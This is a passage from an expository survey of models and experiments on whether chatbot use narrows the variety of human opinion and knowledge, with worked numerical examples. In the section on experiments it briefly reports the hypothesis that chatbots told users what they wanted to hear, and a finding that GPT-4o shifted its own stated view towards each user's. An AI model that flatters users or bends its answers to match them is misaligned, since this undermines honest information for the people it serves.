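In pure drift, learners change what they pass on only by chance. People who pass on a language or a story also reshape it to suit what they find plausible or easy to learn. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what this reshaping leads to if every learner reasons by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence.

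Each learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every language she might learn. The higher the probability, the less evidence she needs to adopt that language. She hears some sentences from the previous learner and multiplies each language's prior probability by the probability that a speaker of that language would produce those sentences. She then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives her posterior. Finally, she picks a language at random according to the posterior probabilities and speaks it to the next learner.

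Griffiths and Kalish proved that, as the chain grows, the probability that a learner speaks a given language approaches that language's prior probability. The first speaker's language has no effect in the end, because that speaker's sentences enter the chain only once, while the prior enters again with every learner. The amount each learner hears affects only how quickly the probabilities reach the prior. They stop changing at that point because the sentences learners hear are then, on average, exactly what they expected to hear, so their posteriors average out to the prior.

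In one of their examples, two languages agree about half of all objects. Speakers make mistakes 5% of the time, each learner hears one example, and the prior is 60% for the first language and 40% for the second. If the chain starts with a speaker of the second language, their formulas give the first learner a 36% chance of speaking the first language, the second learner 50%, and the fifth 59%. The same holds for a very large population in which everyone learns from a random member, except that 60% is then the share of people who speak the first language.

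A chain of people can therefore lose variety without any AI. People might start with a wide range of views about eating meat, based on what they had seen. If each later generation learned only from the previous one's remarks, views that people find hard to accept would become as rare as they are in the prior. The chain narrows only if the prior is narrower than the starting views. If everyone started with the same chatbot answer and then learned only from other people, variety would grow until it matched the prior. The effect of adding model text only once would fade in the same way. But chatbots answer questions in every generation, so they influence the chain as often as the prior does.

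The result changes if learners choose the language with the highest posterior probability instead of picking at random. In the example, the favoured language then ends up with a share of about 95% for any prior preference between just over 50% and just under 95%. Even if everyone leans only slightly towards one view, the chain comes close to unanimity. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, also showed that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases. It isn't clear which kind of learner people resemble more. Griffiths and Kalish cite evidence that people often choose in proportion to probability, but say that researchers have not explored the question in depth for language.

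*Iterated Learning* (2007) tested the theory on people. Each participant learned from the previous participant's answers how one quantity depended on another. Over successive participants, the answers moved towards the learners' own biases, as the theory predicted.

The proof's assumptions fit the dispute about chatbots less well. It assumes that all the learners share one prior, but a Jain family and a ranching family have different priors. It also assumes that they learn only from one another's words, whereas the sceptics think that observing the world is what mainly protects people. If each learner also saw some cattle farms for herself, new evidence would enter every generation and the prior alone would no longer decide the result.

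### A worked example of people who mix

Most people move part of the way towards the opinions they hear, rather than copying one whole or picking one at random. In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a model in which people repeatedly average other people's opinions with their own starting opinion, which they never entirely give up. The example below adapts their model to a chatbot, using invented numbers for illustration.

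As in the earlier example, private views about eating meat have a standard deviation of 20 points (a variance of 400). Everyone gets the same answer from a chatbot and states a view that is a fraction w = 0.3 of the way from their private view to that answer, however far apart the two are. People don't influence one another directly, the ends of the scale don't limit their views, and the population is large enough to ignore drift.

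If a person's private view is x and the answer is a, the stated view is (1 − w)x + wa. The answer is the same for everyone, so it shifts the average but adds nothing to the spread. As before, the standard deviation of stated views falls from 20 points to 14, so the variance falls to 0.49 (0.7²) of its original value. If private views don't change, people start from the same private view each time they consult the chatbot, so the standard deviation stays at 14 even if every new version gives a different answer.

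Suppose that people gradually come to believe what they say. After each generation, their private views move a share k of the way towards their stated ones, with k equal to 0.5. A private view then moves kw, or 15%, of the way towards the chatbot's answer. This multiplies the variance of private views by 0.85², or 0.7225, each generation. The variance halves in a little over two generations. After ten, only about 4% of it is left, and the standard deviation has fallen from 20 points to about 4.

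To keep the private variance at its original level, people have to add back 0.2775 every generation, about 28% of the original variance. The calculation assumes that the new differences are unrelated to the views people already hold, to the chatbot's answer and to one another. On the scale for eating meat, each person's view would have to shift every generation by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 10.5 points. That is a lot of movement for a moral opinion if a generation lasts about a year.

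Smaller additions limit the loss but don't prevent it. If people add new variance equal to a share s of the original variance each generation, the private variance settles at s/0.2775 of the original.

| New variance per generation, as a share of the original | Private variance in the long run | Standard deviation of private views | Standard deviation of stated views |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 points | 0 points |
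| 1% | 4% | 3.8 points | 2.7 points |
| 5% | 18% | 8.5 points | 5.9 points |
| 10% | 36% | 12.0 points | 8.4 points |
| 28% | 100% | 20.0 points | 14.0 points |

Even in the last row, stated views keep only 49% of the original variance, because people still move towards the answer when they speak. A survey of private views would show no narrowing, even though the text that trains the next model would be much less varied.

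The amount of new variation needed depends heavily on k, which studies of a single conversation don't measure. In general, people must replace a share 1 − (1 − kw)² of the variance. With w still at 0.3, that share is 6% if k is 0.1 and 51% if k is 1.

### Why ten migrants are not enough here

In the drift model, ten outside items per generation kept 95% of the variety in a sample of any size. Suppose ten newcomers replace ten people in a population of a million each generation. The newcomers' views are spread as widely as the original population's, and their average equals the chatbot's answer. If everyone else copied a random person's view, the population would keep about 95% of its original variance. If everyone else instead moved 15% of the way towards the chatbot's answer, it would keep about 0.004%. Even if newcomers made up 10% of the population each generation, it would keep only 29%.

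The two results differ because drift is random and averages out in large populations, while movement towards a common answer affects a million people as strongly as it affects ten. So the rule that the number of fresh items matters, and not their share, applies to exact copying but not to people who share a chatbot. The size of the human population protects well against drift, which was never likely to be a serious problem among billions of people, but it doesn't protect against movement towards a common answer.

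Drift makes rare views disappear and leaves the others where they were. In the mixing example, all the views move closer together, but the person with the most extreme opinion is still the most extreme. Real people with extreme views may move less than the example assumes. Someone who rates eating meat at 100 might dismiss an answer of 40 outright, whereas the example has her move to 82. If people ignored answers far from their own views, the extremes would survive while the middle narrowed.

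### Shared variation and contrarians

The 28% figure assumes that the new changes in people's views are independent. Often they aren't, because people live through the same events and read the same news. If the changes in any two people's views have a correlation of r, then a share r of the new variance is common to everyone and a share (1 − r) is specific to each person. The common share moves the average but leaves the distances between people unchanged, so only the share (1 − r) offsets the narrowing.

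The amount that people need to add therefore rises from 28% of the original variance to 28%/(1 − r). At a correlation of 0.5, that is about 56%. It would be between 31% and 40% at the correlations usual among human forecasters' errors, 0.1 to 0.3, and about 121% at the 0.77 that Spiro found among language models. Forecast errors differ from opinions about meat, so these figures only show how sensitive the result is to the correlation. The rise in beef prices from the previous section is a case with r close to 1, so it adds almost no variance.

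Contrarians work differently, since they increase the spread directly. Suppose a share c of the population moves away from the chatbot's answer by the same 30% that everyone else moves towards it. Suppose also that the answer equals the average view, and that contrarians are no more common among people with one opinion than among people with another. The distances of ordinary users from the average shrink to 0.7 of what they were, and those of contrarians grow to 1.3. The variance of stated views, relative to the original, is

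(1 − c) × 0.49 + c × 1.69.

This equals 1 when c is 0.425, so 42.5% of people would have to be contrarians to restore the original spread in one step. For other values of w, the required share is (2 − w)/4, which gets closer to half as influence weakens. Both groups then react more weakly, so a small minority of contrarians can't offset a large majority of followers.

If the AI's answer is far from the average view, fewer contrarians are needed to restore the original variance, because the two groups' average views also move apart. With an answer 20 points from the average, 36% would be enough. Either way, the distribution still differs from the original. When the answer equals the average, ordinary users' views have a standard deviation of 14 points and contrarians' views have one of 26, so more views than before are close to the average and more are at the extremes.

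The balance doesn't last if private views follow stated ones. With k at 0.5, the contrarians' distances from the answer grow by 15% each generation until they reach the ends of the scale, while everyone else keeps converging. The variance could then be higher than at the start, even though most people agreed with the chatbot.

### Several models instead of one

The mathematical models so far assume that everyone uses the same chatbot. If people use several chatbots whose answers differ, the others may restore some of the variety that each one removes. In Hodel and West's experiments on pooled retraining, the best number of AI models rose with the number of rounds, and was still rising when they extended the experiment from ten rounds to twenty.

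Their explanation is that a model learns little from its own output, which mostly repeats what it already represents, while another model trained on different text may learn something new from it. But splitting a fixed body of text leaves each model with less to train on, which does the most harm at the start, when the text is all human.

The number of models matters less than how much they differ. Adding similar models did not prevent collapse. Two models trained on different halves of the text did better than two trained on the same half, and pairing OPT-125m with GPT-2, a model from another developer, did better than pairing either with a copy of itself. Variety helped more with larger models. With 350 million parameters instead of 125 million, the single model collapsed more severely, and the best number of models over ten rounds rose from four to sixteen. Replacing 10% of each round's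 text with real text helped the single model most but hardly changed the best number of models.

Gilestro gives a formula that applies to rare opinions as well as to how well models predict text. Suppose each of N models holds a rare argument with probability h, and the correlation between models is ρ. The chance that at least one model holds it is ρh + (1 − ρ)(1 − (1 − h)^N). If h is 20%, the chance is 67% for five independent models. At a correlation of 0.8, it falls to 29%, and adding more models cannot raise it above 36%.

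Someone must then pick up the argument. If the next model trains on the average of five models' outputs, an argument that only one of them makes gets a fifth of the weight it had. After another round of averaging, it may be rarer still. Gilestro found that averaging cancels the benefit of having several parent models, but that combining them so that each parent keeps its strongest contribution preserves it. The same might be true of people. A reader who asks five chatbots about eating meat and looks for the most surprising argument would preserve more of the variety than one who asks for a summary of what they agree on.

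In the mixing example, the two chatbots' answers would have to be very far apart to restore the original spread. Suppose half the population uses a chatbot that rates eating meat at 40, the other half uses one that rates it at 60, and people choose between them regardless of their views. The chatbots' answers then have a variance of 100. With w at 0.3, they add 0.09 × 100 = 9 to the stated variance of 196, which raises the standard deviation from 14.0 points to 14.3. To bring it back to 20, the two answers would have to be about 95 points apart on the 100-point scale.

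People might instead choose the chatbot whose answer is closer to their own view, as readers do with newspapers. If the population's views form a bell curve centred on 50, the standard deviation of stated views would then be about 16.5 points. Most of that gain comes from the chatbots preserving more of people's existing differences.

Over many generations, private views stay more varied if each person keeps using the same chatbot. Suppose private views move 15% of the way towards the chatbot's answer each generation, and nobody adds anything new. If users choose between the two chatbots at random each time, the standard deviation of their private views settles at just under 3 points. If they always return to the same one, it settles at 10, with half the population at 40 and the other half at 60.

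## Economic and evolutionary models: when people choose whether to find out for themselves

The models in the previous section fix the supply of new variation in advance. In practice, much of it takes work that people can choose not to do. A journalist who wants to know how slaughterhouses treat their staff can spend a month interviewing them or a minute asking a chatbot. If the chatbot's answer is good enough, she will probably skip the interviews, and the next chatbot will have nothing new from her to train on. But if everyone skips them, the answers become unreliable and interviews may become worth the trouble again. How much new variation people end up adding depends on what they gain by finding out for themselves, and on whether they can tell what they are missing.

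### Peterson's simulation

Peterson's simulation has 25 people and represents the "truth" as a bell-shaped curve with fairly wide tails (a Student's t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom). Points near the centre stand for common knowledge and points in the tails for rare knowledge, though he means this only as a metaphor.

In each round, a person can pay full price for a random draw from the whole distribution, pay less for an AI draw, or do nothing. The full-price draw is like a historian's work through an archive. The AI draw always lies within 0.75 standard deviations of the mean, and roughly 40% of the true distribution lies outside that range.

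Public knowledge is a smooth curve fitted to the 100 most recent draws of both kinds. The payoff from a draw is how far it moves the public curve towards the truth, multiplied by a personal factor for how keen or able the person is. If everyone has neglected the tails, a draw from them has a much larger payoff than another draw from the centre, which gives people a reason to correct the narrowing.

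Nobody knows in advance what a draw will be worth, so people rely on estimates. Everyone sees what each kind of draw earned in the last round and moves their estimate towards that figure, by 5% of the gap in the default version. Someone who valued AI draws at 0.10 and saw them earn 0.02 would lower her estimate to 0.096. The updating formula in the 2024 preprint has the opposite sign and would raise the estimate to 0.104. This is probably a misprint, since in the results people who update faster avoid more of the damage.

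Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and treats the public curve as the full range of knowledge. Even people who pay full price then search only within that range, and the AI's limits narrow in proportion to it.

Peterson measured how far public knowledge ended up from the truth using the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 (identical curves) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI draws cost as much as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were 50% cheaper. In the preprint, Peterson describes the last two results as "2.3 or 3.2 times" further from the truth. The first ratio is about right, allowing for rounding, but 0.40 is roughly 4.4 times 0.09.

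The speed at which people learned had a large effect. At any given discount, public knowledge narrowed more when people hardly updated their estimates, while quick updating could offset a larger discount. The simulation makes this learning easier than it may be in practice, because everyone sees the payoff to rare knowledge one round later. A historian may wait decades for anyone to notice that her archive mattered, and people can't see the payoff from research that was never done.

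Generational turnover made the loss grow over time. Without it, public knowledge lost at most the tails beyond the AI's limits and then stopped changing. For example, suppose everyone bought only AI draws from an ordinary bell curve. The standard deviation of public knowledge would fall to 42% of its original value. If the next generation took that narrower bell curve for the truth and did the same, it would fall to 17% of the original, and a generation later to 7%. The loss in the simulation was less extreme because some people kept buying full draws. It made little difference whether a new generation arrived every three rounds or every twenty.

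The results also depend on where Peterson assumed the AI's limits lie. With limits at two standard deviations, the damage was minimal. People can also shift the limits by asking differently. When Peterson asked chatbots of the time which philosophers had written about human well-being, they named Aristotle far more often than anyone else. Asking for philosophers from a named region raised an index of evenness from 0.55 to 0.86, where 1 means every name is equally common.

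### Rogers' paradox

The people in Peterson's model could do better by ignoring the easier source. In a model that the anthropologist Alan Rogers published in 1988, the easier source does no harm but brings no lasting benefit.

In a simple example, farmers need to know when to sow in a climate that sometimes changes. Some run test plots, which cost money but reveal the right date. Others copy the date a randomly chosen neighbour used last year, which is free. While few people copy, most of the neighbours they copy have tested, so copiers do almost as well as testers without the expense, and copying spreads. Soon copiers are mostly copying other copiers, and some of the dates they copy are years out of date. Copying stops spreading when it pays the same as testing.

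Farmers who test still earn what they always did, a good harvest minus the cost of the test plots. If farmers who copy earn the same, the average farmer is no better off than when everyone tested. This result is called Rogers' paradox. It seems wrong because people have obviously gained from learning from one another, and researchers have spent decades looking for what the model leaves out.

### When people write the chatbot's training text

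Le replaces the neighbour with a chatbot. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0. People who find out for themselves are always right, but doing so takes c off their payoff, so they end up with 1 − c. Asking the chatbot takes almost nothing off the payoff and gives the right answer with probability a, the chatbot's accuracy. Both groups write down the answers they got, and Le trains each new version of the chatbot on what they write.

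If the chatbot's accuracy, a, is above 1 − c, people stop finding out for themselves, less of the training text is fresh, and accuracy falls. If a is below 1 − c, some people go back to finding out for themselves and accuracy recovers. Accuracy settles at 1 − c, where people do equally well either way. Everyone's payoff is then 1 − c, the same as it would be without the chatbot.

How many people must find out depends on how fast the world changes. Let u be the probability that a fact changes between one chatbot and the next, and f the fresh fraction. If copying is otherwise perfect, accuracy in the next generation is

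a′ = (1 − u)[f + (1 − f)a].

The training text is right about a fact if someone found it out or if the last chatbot had it right, provided the fact hasn't changed since. The table assumes a cost of 0.3, a 5% chance of change, and that people write all the training text. Each row shows where accuracy would settle if the share of people who find out stayed fixed.

| People who find out for themselves | Chatbot's accuracy | Average payoff |
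|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 38% | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 12% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The population does best when about 38% of people find out for themselves. But at that point asking the chatbot has a payoff of 0.88 and finding out only 0.70, so people switch to asking until just 12% still find out for themselves and the gain has disappeared. Those who find out bear the whole burden, while everyone who later asks the chatbot shares the benefit. In Le's simulation, average payoffs also rose after the chatbot arrived and then fell back, so a study of early users would show only the rise.

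Peterson suggests that for every hundred people who read a summary of a book, one person should read the book. In this example, one in a hundred would keep the chatbot right only 16% of the time. (A book, unlike the facts in the example, doesn't change.)

Other assumptions raise the share of people who must find out for themselves but leave accuracy at 0.70. If chatbots write half of the training text, the share rises from 12% to 25%. If they write more than 88% of it, asking them is no longer worthwhile. If each round of copying loses 10% of the facts, 29% of people must find out for themselves, and 19% must do so even in a world where nothing changes. Le also simulated a chatbot that always gives the most common answer in its training text. This chatbot doesn't give a new fact until most of the text has caught up, which raises the fresh fraction needed from 12% to 32%.

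This is partly good news for variety, because the fresh fraction can't fall to zero. If it did, the chatbot would become so unreliable that finding out would be worthwhile again. But the level at which the fraction settles depends on the cost of finding out. Applied to one subject at a time, the formula implies that chatbots will be least reliable where finding out is hardest. If the facts of a rare disease cost 0.8 to establish, accuracy on them settles at 0.2. Rare facts are often hard to establish, so the tails could lose the most, though never everything.

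### Unequal costs and cheap checking

The result that nobody gains depends on everyone facing the same cost. Le also let costs vary evenly between 0 and 0.6, keeping the average at 0.3, and had chatbots write 30% of the training text. Accuracy settled at 0.81. Only the roughly one third of people whose cost was below 0.19 still found out for themselves, and they did no better than before. Someone with a cost of 0.6 gained the most, with their payoff rising from 0.40 to 0.81. The average payoff rose from 0.70 to 0.84.

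The chatbot helps the people who find learning hardest, but fresh text now comes only from those who find it easiest. If these writers are mostly professional researchers with similar training, they may add less variety than one would expect from a group that size.

Checking changes the outcome more. Suppose testing a chatbot's answer against the world lowers a person's payoff by 0.05, and they also lose the full 0.3 only if the answer is wrong. When the chatbot is right 70% of the time, people who check get 1 − 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.86, while others get 0.70. Checking therefore spreads, and the chatbot improves because checkers write only what is true. This continues until the chatbot's accuracy reaches 0.93, when asking without checking gives the same payoff as checking. The average payoff is then also 0.93.

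Le proves that this outcome is stable. If some people stop checking, the chatbot gets worse, and checking then has a higher payoff than trusting it. This outcome holds as long as a check costs less than c(1 − c), which is 0.21 when c is 0.3. By the same formulas, about 68% of people would have to check if people wrote all the training text, and about 98% if chatbots wrote 30% of it.

A check also has to draw on evidence from outside AI output. A reader who follows a chatbot's citation to a page written by another chatbot has made the effort to check without getting any such evidence.

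These results are theoretical. Le confirmed them by simulating the same assumptions, but has not tested the settling points or the benefit of checking on trained models or real users. One part of the theory does have experimental support, since models in Le's experiments with invented people gave more outdated answers the faster the facts changed. Real users also don't know how often a chatbot is wrong, and they will not go back to finding out for themselves if they never notice the mistakes. The average may also fall below its old level. Le cites a model by Fabian Baumann and colleagues in which generative AI can leave people worse off than they were before it existed.

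### Overriding the AI

Before Le's work, Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, simulated 1,000 people who could learn alone or from an AI. The best way to behave had a 1% chance of changing at each step. Learning alone worked about 63% of the time after penalties. With no AI, 58% of the population behaved in the best way in the long run. Adding an AI that people could use without a penalty, and that copied the population's average at every step, did not change that figure.

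They then tried two kinds of caution. In one, they made the AI unavailable whenever people could expect to do better alone. People relied on it much less, but the population was no better informed. This makes sense, because keeping people away from a bad source only leaves them with what they could have learned alone.

In the other, people consulted the AI and learned alone if its answer failed. This raised the population's long-run knowledge because people had two chances to succeed, though the gain was smaller when the world was changing very fast. If the AI is right 58% of the time and learning alone works 63% of the time, at least one succeeds about 84% of the time.

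The second rule assumes that people can recognise a failed answer and that doing so doesn't reduce their payoff, whereas in Le's model each check reduces the checker's payoff. A farmer who sows on the wrong date will find out at harvest, but someone who gets a false account of a historical event may never find out. Collins and colleagues cite research suggesting that people sometimes mistake incorrect AI output for correct output.

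Using the AI may also make people worse at learning alone. In a further simulation, each time a person learned from the AI, their chance of success when learning alone fell by 10%, so after ten uses it was about a third of what it had been. Long-run knowledge was lower than when people overrode the AI and lost no skill. It stayed high when people could also learn from one another, even though this carried a larger penalty than using the AI. Over time they switched to learning from other people, which did not reduce their skill.

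Collins and colleagues also let the AI learn from the world directly, as a system might by running code or experiments. When learning took it few resources and it was usually right, the population's knowledge improved substantially, whether or not people checked. When it was often wrong and kept learning anyway, knowledge got worse unless people could override it. Such an AI would weaken the argument that someone must keep putting in the effort to find things out. It would increase variety less, because everyone who asked it would get the same discovery.

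### When knowledge loses its value

In Le's model, people have more reason to find out for themselves as the chatbot gets worse. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model in which people instead have less reason to learn anything as shared knowledge declines.

The model separates general knowledge, such as what causes anaemia, from knowledge of a particular case, such as why this patient has it. A doctor needs both, and knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge. As in Kallel and El Louadi's example of the difficult diagnosis, her work on a patient also adds a little to general knowledge. She ignores that contribution when she decides how hard to work, so if an AI tells her about the patient, she works less and contributes less to general knowledge.

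General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. If doctors contribute less, the shared stock falls, which makes knowing about a particular patient less useful and reduces effort further. No doctor here can rebuild general knowledge alone, whereas a doctor in Le's model could always recover the truth by incurring c.

Whether the stock can fall to zero depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. Acemoglu and colleagues set the cost of effort e at e^α/α, where α is greater than 1. When the stock X is very small, the effort needed to keep it from shrinking is proportional to X², and the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to the power 1/(2(α − 1)). If the stock then halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to 25% of its previous level. If α is 2, the quadratic cost common in economics, the effort people choose falls only to 71%, and the stock recovers.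 If α is 1.2, the effort they choose falls to 18%, and the stock keeps shrinking.

The threshold is α = 1.25. Below it, a 1% fall in the reward for effort cuts effort by more than 4%, and a community that starts with too little knowledge will lose it even without AI. More accurate AI raises the amount of knowledge a community needs to avoid this loss. Past some level of accuracy, general knowledge disappears however much the community started with. Acemoglu and colleagues call this total loss "knowledge collapse", a term Peterson uses for a loss in the range of knowledge.

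Smaller losses don't require such a strong response. At any value of α, more accurate AI reduces effort and leaves the next generation with less general knowledge than it would otherwise have had. Up to a point, better decisions about particular cases can make up for this. Beyond that point, more accurate AI makes people worse off in the long run, so Acemoglu and colleagues consider deliberately making its advice less precise. Better pooling of what people learn always helps in their model, because more people benefit from the same effort.

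In their reply, Kallel and El Louadi accept the mechanism but stress that it depends on certain conditions. Nobody has measured how strongly effort responds to AI accuracy, and they expect the response to be weak where professional norms, curiosity or formal duties keep people working. For example, a doctor who must document a diagnosis doesn't stop thinking about it as soon as an AI offers one. They also point out that AI has raised productivity in some workplaces. If people systematically spend the time they save on harder problems that add to public knowledge, the mechanism would fail outright. They think deliberately making AI worse is politically unrealistic and would rather improve how people pool knowledge.

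Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI can't produce general knowledge in the model. That is true of the main version, but an extension in the original paper adds data that AI generates without human effort. As long as such data can't fully replace people's contributions, the main results hold, except that knowledge falls to a low level instead of zero. The two critics' point about measurement is harder to answer, because total collapse requires effort to fall by more than 4% for every 1% cut in its reward. Without evidence of such a strong response, the milder decline is more plausible than collapse.

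### Why useful habits can spread and still slow progress

People also copy one another's ways of using AI. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) compares complementary use, in which people ask AI for suggestions but do most of the work themselves, with substitution, in which they let AI produce most of the result.

Their model builds on one by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few happen to do better, and the next generation copies the best of those. Progress therefore depends on outliers. If N people copy the best person, d is the typical shortfall and b measures how much results vary, then the best new result exceeds the old one on average by

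b(ln N + 0.577) − d.

In their main comparison, Zhong and colleagues assume that complementary use of AI cuts the shortfall by 20% and the spread by 5%, and that substitution cuts both by half. The table applies those cuts to an invented population of 1,000, with d at 4 and b at 1.

| How everyone uses AI | Average learner's distance below the person copied | Progress of the best result per generation |
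|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| As a complement | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| As a substitute | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Substitution brings the average learner closest to the best person, but it halves the rate at which that person improves. In simulations by Zhong and colleagues, populations that adopted substitution led at first, but those that adopted complementary use overtook them after 18 generations.

People choose between the habits by looking at results. In a mixed population, everyone copies whoever does best, so those who substitute benefit from outliers that other people produce. They get better results on average, so others imitate them until everyone substitutes. This happens without anyone making a mistake, since each person copied someone more successful.

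Zhong and colleagues find that competition between groups can preserve complementary use if the boundaries between groups are strong. A group full of complementary users improves faster, and other groups may imitate it or lose out to it. If the boundaries are weak, the habit that is more successful for individuals spreads from one group to the next before the slower group benefit appears. A research field with its own training and standards might have strong enough boundaries, but freelance writers who all compete in one market probably would not.

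The size of AI's effects in this model is an assumption. If AI reduced people's mistakes without making their results more alike, there would be no conflict between individual and group. Complementary use even speeds up progress in the example above, because it removes much of the error but very little of the spread.

### What collapse and escape require

| Model | What goes wrong, and when | What prevents it |
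|---|---|---|
| Peterson | Public knowledge narrows when AI is cheap, people learn slowly what rare knowledge is worth, and each generation takes the narrowed range for the whole | Payoffs to rare knowledge that people notice quickly; AI that covers more of the range |
| Le | Accuracy falls to 1 − c when people can ask instead of finding out, and with equal costs nobody gains | Checks that are cheap, reach the world and are used by most people |
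| Collins and colleagues | AI brings no lasting gain, and using it can erode people's ability to learn alone | Overriding wrong answers; learning from other people; AI that learns reliably from the world |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | General knowledge disappears when effort responds very strongly to its reward and AI is accurate enough | Effort that responds less; better pooling of what people learn; less precise AI |
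| Zhong and colleagues | Progress slows when people imitate the most successful individuals, who let AI do most of the work | Competition between groups with strong boundaries |

Only Peterson's model and the one by Zhong and colleagues deal with variety directly. The others are about whether people end up right, and a population can be right about everything and still think alike. Even so, in every model except the economic one, people recover because being wrong or missing something has a visible consequence. A farmer returns to his test plots after a failed harvest, and people reconsider how they use AI when a rival group succeeds.

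Opinions about eating meat rarely have consequences of this kind. Nobody loses money by never hearing the best argument for a view they reject, so they have no particular reason to look for it. If fresh variance on moral and political questions came only from deliberate effort, these models would give little reason to expect people to supply more of it as it became scarce.

Much of the fresh variance people add doesn't come from effort. A man who grew up beside a slaughterhouse learned about it by living there, without ever deciding to find out, and cheaper AI doesn't take that knowledge away. These models apply instead to a journalist choosing between interviewing him and asking a chatbot.

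## Experiments on opinions: how far people move towards a model's claims

When people ask a chatbot instead of finding out for themselves, the effect on variety depends on what they do with the answer. The mixing example assumed that everyone moved 30% of the way towards the chatbot's answer, an uptake weight of 0.3. Several experiments have measured how far people move, and a few have also checked whether they end up more alike.

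### Movement and spread

Suppose Ana rates a carbon tax at 3 on a scale from 0 to 10 and Ben rates it at 7. Each talks to a chatbot and changes their rating by one point. If both move towards the middle, they end up at 4 and 6, and the gap between them halves. If both come to favour the tax more, they end up at 4 and 8, as far apart as before. If each becomes surer of their own side, they end up at 2 and 8, and the gap grows by half. A researcher who reported only the average size of the change would report one point in all three cases.

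Persuasion studies mostly report the average rating, which moves only in the second case and can move a long way without the spread of opinion narrowing. In the mixing example, the spread narrows because people who start far from the chatbot's answer move further towards it than people who start close. To find out whether that happens in practice, researchers have to measure the spread before and after.

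### Conversations with six models

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) asked 4,088 Americans to rate policy proposals from 0 to 10, talk to a chatbot and rate the proposals again. The 65 proposals included a wealth tax, ranked-choice voting and rules for how humanlike chatbots should be. Each participant talked to one of six models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Nobody instructed the models to persuade. Three quarters of the participants discussed the topic they had rated, for ten minutes on average. The others talked about travel, so the researchers could see how much ratings change without any discussion of the topic.

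All the proposals came from earlier deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts, and answers the same survey questions before and after. Hewitt and colleagues could therefore compare the effect of talking to a chatbot with that of talking to other people.

About 44% of the people who discussed policy with a chatbot said it had changed their views. Their ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on questions about US politics and 1.30 points on rules for chatbots, counting changes in either direction. These figures overstate the chatbots' influence, because people's answers vary a little when they answer the same question twice.

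The spread of opinion, measured by the standard deviation of ratings, rose by 0.11 points on the political questions and by 0.10 on the chatbot questions, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican widened by 0.03 points after the chatbot conversations, which could easily be due to chance. In the polls, it had narrowed by 0.31 points.

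The increase in spread is weak evidence that chatbots make people's opinions diverge. It was statistically significant when the researchers compared ratings before and after, but not when they compared it with the group that talked about travel (p = 0.07). The evidence against a large narrowing is stronger. If the standard deviation had started at 3 points and everyone had moved 10% of the way towards a common answer, it would have fallen by 0.3 points, which would have been easy to see next to changes of 0.1.

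However, average opinion shifted in similar ways whichever model people talked to, and these shifts tended to go in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. A shared influence moved the average without bringing people closer together, as in the case where Ana and Ben both become keener on the tax.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have failed to reduce disagreement because they told users what they wanted to hear, which people with opposing views do less often, but they did not test this explanation. Their measure of spread covers only ratings, so it would not show whether people's reasons became more similar.

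### When the model moves towards the user

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured changes in both the person and the model during a conversation. They recruited 266 Americans and gave each a controversial question, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. One group debated the question with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to oppose the participant's view. A second group debated a version that also had the participant's personal details and earlier answers. A control group read a single opposing statement and could search the web.

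On a five-point scale, people who debated the standard chatbot changed their ratings by an average of 0.87 points in either direction. The control group changed theirs by 0.75, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who debated the personalised chatbot changed theirs by 0.93. The researchers also asked the model for its own rating after each debate. The model's rating had changed by 1.19 points in the standard version and 1.48 in the personalised one, mostly towards the person's.

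Jiang and colleagues conclude that human opinions barely shifted. People who used the standard chatbot changed their opinions by only 0.12 points more than the control group, about 4% of the average starting gap of 3.46 points between person and model. But the 4% probably understates the uptake weight, because the control group had also read an opposing argument and because the measure ignores the direction in which people moved.

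The gap itself gives a better estimate. It shrank by 1.75 points, and the model's changes can account for at most 1.19 of them. The participants must have covered at least the other 0.56 points, or 16% of the starting gap. They can't have covered more than 0.87 points, or 25%. (Some of this movement may have had nothing to do with the chatbot, since people who give an extreme rating often give a milder one the second time.)

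A chatbot that shifts its answer towards each user's view narrows the spread of views less than one that gives everyone the same answer. If its answer moves a share b of the way towards the user's view, a user with uptake weight w moves only w(1 − b) of the way towards the original answer. With w at 0.3 and b at 0.34, roughly the shift in this study, the standard deviation of stated views about eating meat would fall from 20 points to about 16, compared with 14 if everyone got the same answer. If the chatbot adopted each user's view completely, it would cause no narrowing. If it stated each user's view more strongly than the user did, it could push users apart.

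Such a chatbot preserves differences but adds no fresh variance, and what one person tells it doesn't automatically reach the next user. One participant described how compulsory community service at school had led to a love of volunteering, and GPT-4o moved closer to the participant's position. Anyone who asked GPT-4o about community service the next day would not have benefited from that story unless the model's developer had trained a new version on the conversation.

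### What research on advice adds

Psychologists had measured how people use advice long before chatbots existed. In a typical experiment, a participant estimates something, such as the weight of a bull, then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final answer. The "weight of advice" is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

This is the same quantity as the uptake weight. Someone who guesses 800 kg, is told 1,000 kg and settles on 860 kg has a weight of 0.3.

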